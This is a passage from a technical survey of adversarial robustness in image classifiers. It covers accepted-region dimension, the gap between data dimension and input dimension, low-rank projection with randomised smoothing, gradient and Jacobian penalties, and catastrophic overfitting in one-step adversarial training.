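where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the expected squared difference between two random coordinates is 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains in the other d directions, where the ellipsoid extends some way towards the point.

With D = 3,072 and radii chosen to imitate an ordinary network, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, so the distance falls from about 22 to 7. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is typically about four times as far away as such an attack can reach.

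The region's size matters as much as its dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be about 21.6 from a random point, nearly as far as a single point would be. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone does not determine the distance.

The measurements on real networks agree with the general idea. Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, regions of lower dimension were further from random noise, and the networks were more robust. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern when Salvatore and colleagues tested one class. There are several reasons not to read the correlation as cause and effect:

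- The sampling method may produce part of it. In a fragile network, the gradient has to move the noise only slightly before the network becomes confident, so the samples are still close to random noise, which has nearly full dimension. The measured dimension and the distance from noise are then largely the same measurement.
- The threshold of 90% confidence does not treat all networks alike. Ordinary networks often exceed 95% on real photographs, whereas robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident when they are right. For a robust network, the accepted region therefore leaves out most real images of the class.
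- The robust networks come from RobustBench, where every competitive entry uses adversarial training. Adversarial training could make a network robust and shrink its accepted regions without the second effect causing the first.

Robustness does not always require accepted regions to be as low-dimensional as natural images, though Salvatore and colleagues suggest it does. Suppose the first pixel value is 0 for every image of one class and 1 for every image of the other, and a network classifies by whether that value exceeds 0.5. An attacker has to change that value by at least 0.5 to succeed, so the network is very robust. But it ignores the other 3,071 values, so its accepted regions extend across all of those directions and include a great deal of noise.

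In this example, the representation has one dimension, while the accepted regions have nearly the maximum possible dimension. More generally, a network that discards a direction of the input accepts any change in that direction. Lowering the dimension of a representation can therefore raise the dimension of the accepted region, so the correlation over 18 networks does not support a penalty on representations.

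### The gap between data and input dimension

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) compares the dimension of the data (the intrinsic dimension) with that of the input space (the ambient dimension). An attack that stays within the directions in which the data vary tends to change what the image shows, so a person might also change their answer. An attack that leaves those directions can fool the network without a person noticing anything relevant.

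Melamed and colleagues had explained such vulnerability by weights that ordinary training leaves at their initial values. Haldar and colleagues give an explanation that does not depend on the initial weights. In their model, each class consists of clusters, and every cluster has a small random offset in the directions that carry no real signal. These offsets differ between clusters, so they help the network to fit the training labels, and training gives them weight. With g such directions in a two-layer ReLU network that has finished training, an attacker needs a perturbation whose largest entry is at most of the order

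d · √(2 log 2g) / (c · g · τ)

where d is the dimension of the data, τ is the typical size of the offset in each direction, and c is the share of clusters that belong to the rarer class. Under their assumptions, this bound shrinks to zero as g grows. The ℓ2 length of the same perturbation levels off instead, because the attacker is spreading a fixed total over more and more directions.

They tested the idea by enlarging images without adding information. A three-pixel grey border around MNIST digits raises the input dimension from 784 to 1,156 but leaves all distances between images unchanged. As the border widened, networks could withstand only smaller attacks, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For photographs of dogs and churches, the dimension estimated from nearest neighbours was about 29 at 64 by 64 pixels and 31 at 320 by 320, but networks trained at the higher resolution lost more accuracy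 under the same ℓ∞ budget.

Whether higher resolution makes a network easier to fool can depend on the norm. At higher resolution, an ℓ∞ attacker controls more pixels and so has a larger total budget. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on the same photographs at four resolutions and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool them on 90% of images. For an adversarially trained 50-layer network that identifies vegetable seeds, this was 0.000242 at 64 by 64 pixels and 0.0000432 at 400 by 400. The network therefore became easier to fool as measured by the typical change per value, which fell from about 4/255 to 1.7/255, but harder to fool as measured by the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation, which rose from about 1.7 to 4.6.

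Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also test a common theoretical explanation, that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread widely over the input space. They estimate the volume that real image classes occupy and find that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, so the assumption of widely spread classes fails for these images. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks makes high-resolution images easier to attack.

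In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) estimated the dimension around a single image from the distances to its nearest neighbours. The estimate was higher around adversarial examples than around normal images, and the difference grew in deeper layers. This is consistent with the idea that attacks move images away from the directions in which the data vary. They used this difference to detect attacks, but ran those attacks at default settings and did not search for the strongest ones.

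### Removing the unused directions

If the vulnerability lies in directions along which the data hardly vary, a designer can remove those directions before the image reaches the network. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, do this with a fixed projection. Each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, and they keep only the 200 directions in which the training images vary most. The network receives the projected image, so a perturbation in any removed direction has no effect.

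They combine the projection with randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into one with a guaranteed radius. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the most common class has probability p₁ and the next most common has p₂, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. In practice, the designer estimates the probabilities from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

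More noise gives a larger radius as long as the network can still recognise the image. Noise in all n directions has a typical length of σ√n, but projecting it onto r directions reduces this to σ√r. The designer can therefore raise σ by a factor of up to √(n/r), about 2.26 here, without increasing the noise the network receives. Awasthi and colleagues got the best balance with about half that factor.

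The smoothed classifiers with projection were trained adversarially and compared with those from an earlier method, which used adversarial training without projection. On CIFAR-10, both methods could reach 35% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. Clean accuracy was about 65% with the projection and 50% without it. At very small radii the earlier method did better, because the projection discards some useful information.

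The projection also helps to turn an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ one. Without it, the conversion divides the ℓ2 radius by √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, this is √3,072, or about 55. With it, the divisor is the greatest ℓ2 length that a perturbation with entries between −1 and 1 can have after projection, which lies between √r and √n for a projection onto r directions. Awasthi and colleagues kept the divisor low by looking for directions that involve few coordinates, and proved that it is at most 30.2 for CIFAR-10. The same ℓ2 guarantee then covers ℓ∞ perturbations about 1.8 times as large. However, they measured these perturbations in a frequency representation of the image, not in pixels, so the result does not directly apply to the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel.

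This is the best evidence that low dimension can help, because the guarantees do not depend on any attack. But the method relies on the data being low-dimensional, not on a learned low-dimensional representation, and the projection alone would not make a network robust. The projection also keeps 600 directions for ten classes, so it does not force the classes into superposition.

### Which claims conflict

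Haldar and colleagues call the gap between data and input dimension the root cause of attacks that people cannot see. Salvatore and colleagues write that the critical factor is the dimension of the accepted region, rather than either of those dimensions. Although these claims conflict, the experiments are compatible. The 18 CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all had the same input space and nearly the same kind of data, so the comparison could not reveal an effect of either dimension. Haldar and colleagues varied the input dimension but did not measure accepted regions.

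Two other findings are compatible, although they appear to conflict. In a simulation with the input dimension fixed at 2,000, Haldar and colleagues found that higher-dimensional data gave more robust networks, whereas Awasthi and colleagues' method benefits from low-dimensional data. The difference is in how the network treats the directions that the data does not use. An ordinary network learns to respond to them, so it becomes more vulnerable as their number grows. If a projection makes the network ignore them, having more of them to remove is an advantage.

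Haldar and colleagues point out that adversarial training raises the dimension of the training data to that of the input space, because attacked images differ from the originals in every direction. Yet the networks it produces have accepted regions of lower dimension, according to Salvatore and colleagues, and fewer features per dimension, according to Gorton and Lewis. Whether robustness goes with low dimension therefore depends on what has the dimension.

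The work of Sanyal and colleagues conflicts directly with that of Stevinson and colleagues, because both concern the dimension of a learned representation. Sanyal and colleagues' penalised network could classify most clean images into 20 classes using only five directions. According to the interference theory, packing 20 classes so tightly should make a network easier to fool, but Sanyal and colleagues reported small to moderate gains in robustness. Neither claim has strong evidence from image classifiers. The gains were measured against attacks that may have failed, and the vision transformers with narrow bottlenecks were hardly less robust than those with wide ones. Running AutoAttack at several small budgets on networks that differ only in bottleneck width would test both claims. The 50-layer residual networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained would suit this test, because their clean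 accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width from two to ten dimensions.

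## Penalising the output's sensitivity to the input

Whether a low-dimensional representation makes a network more robust depends on how much a small change to the image can change the network's scores. Some regularisers penalise this sensitivity directly. They measure how steep the network is only at the training images, whereas a limit on each layer's spectral norm also restricts steepness far from any image. Training still determines the weights and the number of dimensions.

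### From the worst loss to a gradient penalty

A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about ∇ₓL · δ. The fast gradient sign method makes this change as large as an ℓ∞ budget allows, so

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient, weighted by ε. For an ℓ2 attacker, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ1 norm.

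Suppose a classifier with inputs x₁ and x₂ has margin m = 3x₁ − x₂ and loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 1, the loss is 0.313 and the loss gradient is (−0.81, 0.27), with an ℓ1 norm of 1.08. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.421. The true value is 0.437, because the attacker can reduce the margin to 0.6. For ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.85 and the true value is 1.31.

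*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) uses this approximation to relate gradient penalties to adversarial training. If half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from images under a one-step attack, the total is approximately L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖₁. One-step adversarial training is therefore a gradient penalty, as long as the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Drucker and LeCun proposed the ℓ2 version of the penalty in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

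To check the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training or PGD training, each at many strengths. All the methods gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability, and using the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm in the penalty made little difference. But the attack's budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, and the loss is more likely to be nearly linear at that size than at 8/255.

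### Gradients and image size

The same paper explains why larger images could make networks easier to fool. When an output is connected to d pixel values, designers usually choose random initial weights with a variance of 1/d, so that the output has a similar size for any d. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all d pixel values by ε at once, which can change the output by about ε√d. Doubling the side of a square image quadruples d and so doubles the attacker's effect.

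Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the gradient grows in the same way in deep ReLU networks with random initial weights, almost regardless of their architecture. To test whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew with √d, and so did vulnerability to PGD at a budget of about 0.2/255. Strong PGD training almost removed this dependence on size, but at that strength clean accuracy had begun to fall.

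Haldar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added grey borders to digits, and attributed it to small offsets in the training data. The explanation here requires an assumption about the initial weights but none about the data.

The experiments also showed that, as training continued, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Any penalty on gradients at the training images can therefore overfit, as adversarial training does.

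### The penalties and their costs

In the table below, J is the Jacobian of the logits, z is a unit vector in the direction of the gradient's sign, and h is a short distance. The last row is ELLE, a penalty by Rocamora and others, where a and b are random points within the budget around the image and t is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Target | Penalty | Extra work in each training step |
|---|---|---|
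| Gradient of the loss | ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁ | Differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights |
| Average stretch of the logits | ‖J(x)‖F² | One backward pass per random direction, then differentiating the result |
| Largest stretch of the logits | ‖J(x)‖₂ | One pass forward and one back per round of power iteration, then differentiating the result |
| Curvature of the loss | ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖² | A second input gradient, then differentiating both |
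| Error of the linear prediction | \|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)\| | An input gradient and a search for the worst δ |
| Local linearity (ELLE) | \|tL(a) + (1 − t)L(b) − L(ta + (1 − t)b)\|² | Three evaluations of the loss, with no input gradient |

Computing the squared Frobenius norm of J exactly takes one backward pass per class. A single backward pass is enough to estimate it as C‖vᵀJ‖², where C is the number of classes and v is a random unit vector with one entry per class. The average of this estimate over v equals ‖J‖F².

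Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, penalise the largest singular value of J. They use the same power iteration as Yoshida and Miyato, but apply it to the whole network without ever writing out the matrix. For a ReLU network, the method does the following:

1. It runs the network on the image and records which units are active.
2. It sends a random vector v through the network with the biases removed and the same units active, which gives u = Jv.
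3. It sends u backwards through the network, which gives Jᵀu, and uses the result as the next v.

One round was accurate enough for training. The method was about a hundred times as fast as an exact calculation, but slightly slower than Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on each layer's norm.

The exact penalty improved clean accuracy more reliably than robustness. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, clean accuracy was 96.6% with the exact penalty, 95.7% with the layer-by-layer penalty and 94.4% with neither. Johansson and colleagues attacked the networks at a budget of 32/255 with two gradient attacks (PGD and a variant of it) and Square Attack. The exact penalty did best against both gradient attacks on KMNIST, but no penalty was best across all attacks and both datasets.

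*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) instead penalises the length of the longest row of J, which is the most that any single logit can change per unit of ℓ2 perturbation. On the image datasets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it reports better clean accuracy and robustness than penalties on the Frobenius or spectral norm. Updating the penalty only once every few steps kept the advantage and added almost no training time.

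### When the loss curves nearby

A small gradient at an image does not guarantee a small loss nearby. In the two-input example, multiplying the margin by ten changes no decision, and the boundary stays at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25. But the loss at the point drops to 0.00005 and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient to 0.002. For ε = 0.3, the true worst loss rises from 0.80 to 2.13, while the formula now predicts a value below 0.001. The curvature at the point also falls, so a penalty that compared losses across the whole budget would detect the rise in worst loss, but one that measured curvature only at the point would not.

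Enlarging a network's logits can reduce a penalty on the loss gradient, and shrinking them reduces a penalty on the Jacobian, but neither change makes the network more robust.

One-step adversarial training can fail for a related reason. In what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to classify images at the exact distance of the training attack, but the loss rises at points between the clean image and the attacked one. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a network trained at 8/255 whose accuracy under the one-step attack was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255.

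*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* shows that the failure sets in suddenly as the perturbation budget grows. A wide residual network with plain one-step training on CIFAR-10 kept 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255. At 8/255 its accuracy under attack was 0.0%, although its clean accuracy was still 84.9%.

SORA prevents this failure by taking shorter steps when the loss curves more. Let g be the input gradient before the one-step attack, p its sign and g′ the gradient after the attack. Training computes both gradients with almost no extra work. The next step size is

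α = 0.02 / (1 − p · g′ / ‖g‖₁)

up to a maximum of twice the budget. If the loss is linear, g′ equals g, the denominator is zero and the method uses the maximum. As the gradients diverge, the step shrinks. The method smooths this estimate over batches and draws a random step between 0 and α for each pixel value.

The table shows AutoAttack results at 8/255 for an 18-layer residual network on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, and on 100 classes of ImageNet. N-FGSM adds strong noise before the one-step attack, and AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than the originals.

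| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 1.9% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

The adaptive step was the most important component. Without it, accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues report that ELLE also stayed robust on the harder datasets, but needed much more computation or memory.

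Linear predictions of a network's response become inaccurate well within the usual perturbation budgets. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an image could be moved before the Jacobian's prediction of the change in its representation was off by more than 10%. In seven trained networks, the median distance in random directions was between 0.05/255 and 0.31/255 per pixel value (root mean square). In the most sensitive direction the distance was shorter still, and at about 1.2/255 the squared movement of the representation was at most 3.2% of the predicted value. The spectral norm of the Jacobian therefore greatly overestimates the effect of a perturbation of practical size in that direction.

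Adversarial training did not make the linear prediction accurate over a longer distance. Across adversarially trained 50-layer networks, the median distance over which it stayed accurate in random directions remained between 0.20/255 and 0.23/255, while the predicted squared movement fell by a factor of about 1,700. At larger distances, the actual squared movement in the most strongly trained network reached 658 times the prediction. Szymkowiak and colleagues studied representations rather than the loss, but their results suggest that a small Jacobian at the image is weak evidence of how the network behaves several pixel levels away.

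### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Even so, a penalty on gradients at clean images can produce substantial robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Training started from an ordinary pretrained network and lasted 100 epochs. The comparison network had the same starting point but used adversarial training with three-step PGD at 4/255. The budgets in the table are for AutoAttack, and the last column gives the number of passes through the network per batch.

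| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 5 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 8 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and took 63% as long per batch. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

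The result also passed several checks for gradient masking. The penalised network was 63.6% accurate on adversarial images made using the adversarially trained network, and 54% accurate under white-box PGD. The transfer attack was therefore weaker, as expected without gradient masking. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew, and doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks hardly changed the result. An attack designed for this network might still lower its accuracy.

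Earlier gradient penalties were much less successful, and the main reason appears to be the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU in a 50-layer residual network with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner. These are the AutoAttack results at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 30.0% | 32.6% |
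| SiLU | 30.6% | 33.4% |

With ReLU, the penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 16.9%. The Jacobian of a ReLU network depends on which units are active. A small change to the weights usually doesn't change which units are active, so the derivative of the penalty doesn't account for units switching on or off. When a unit does switch, the Jacobian jumps, and a training step that should have lowered the penalty can raise it.

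Curvature penalties have a similar problem. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which penalises reliance on misleading features, points out that the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere, so penalising them has no effect. It therefore uses GELU.

In the Swin Transformer, the gradient penalty also reduced curvature, which it did not target. The largest curvature of the loss at an image, divided by the length of the gradient, averaged about 10,000 in the ordinary network, 2.15 with the penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training. The gradients of the two robust networks had the same average length. But the penalised network's gradient and curvature grew faster in the direction of an attack, which probably explains why it nearly matched adversarial training at 1/255 but was less robust at 4/255.

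The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradient of a class's logit to follow the edges in the image, without penalising its length. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 35.0%. Training could also have shortened the gradient, so the result does not isolate the effect of direction.

On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, an 18-layer network trained with the gradient penalty had 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. The adversarial training baseline was weak, since Chen and colleagues had measured 47.4% under AutoAttack for a similar network. The penalty is therefore further behind adversarial training in robust accuracy than the 2.5-point gap here suggests.

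It is still unclear how smooth the activation should be when training with a gradient penalty. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation's maximum second derivative in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One activation they used was log(1 + e^(αx))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows and has a maximum second derivative of α/4. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, though they ran each setting only once. GELU and SiLU are below this range, at about 0.8 and 0.5, so a sharper activation might also improve results with the gradient penalty, or it might bring back the problems seen with ReLU.

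### Whether stability can stand in for robustness

Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so a simpler measurement that predicted robustness would be useful. Johansson and colleagues tested one candidate, the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary found by random sampling. On KMNIST, weight decay gave similar distances to the Jacobian penalties but much less protection against attacks. Random samples can easily miss the few directions in which the boundary is close.

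Another candidate is stability, meaning how little an attack moves the network's representations. When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network against the attack it was trained on, the defences ranked in opposite orders on accuracy and stability, largely because the ℓ∞ attack was weak. At a nominal 8/255, its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

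Their full results allow a fairer comparison. The table shows accuracy at each attack's largest budget, which is 32/255 for FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack and 2.0 for the ℓ2 attack.

| Trained on | FGSM | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| ℓ2 attack | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

Of the adversarially trained networks, those trained on the ℓ∞ attack did worst under every attack, including the ℓ∞ attack itself, and the same was true at the next two lower budgets. Training on the ℓ∞ attack was therefore the weakest defence by both accuracy and stability. The best defence depended partly on the measure used. The networks trained on FGSM were the most stable, but those trained on the ℓ2 attack lost less accuracy under the ℓ2 attack.

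Ismalej and colleagues computed the measure of stability after compressing the representations to three dimensions with a method that links each clean image to its attacked version. The strength of the link depends on the distance between the two relative to the network's own average, which could hide some differences between networks. They also report measurements on the original 64-dimensional representations.

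All of these networks were small, with two hidden layers, and were trained on only 1,000 digits. Every attack took a single step, which is a serious limitation when testing the networks trained on FGSM, because one-step training at a large budget can cause catastrophic overfitting. Their clean accuracy was 85.9% at the largest budget, compared with 89.3% for ordinary networks, and Ismalej and colleagues attribute the drop to the known instability of one-step training. Testing with PGD might show that FGSM training, the defence with the most stable representations, gives little robustness at that budget.
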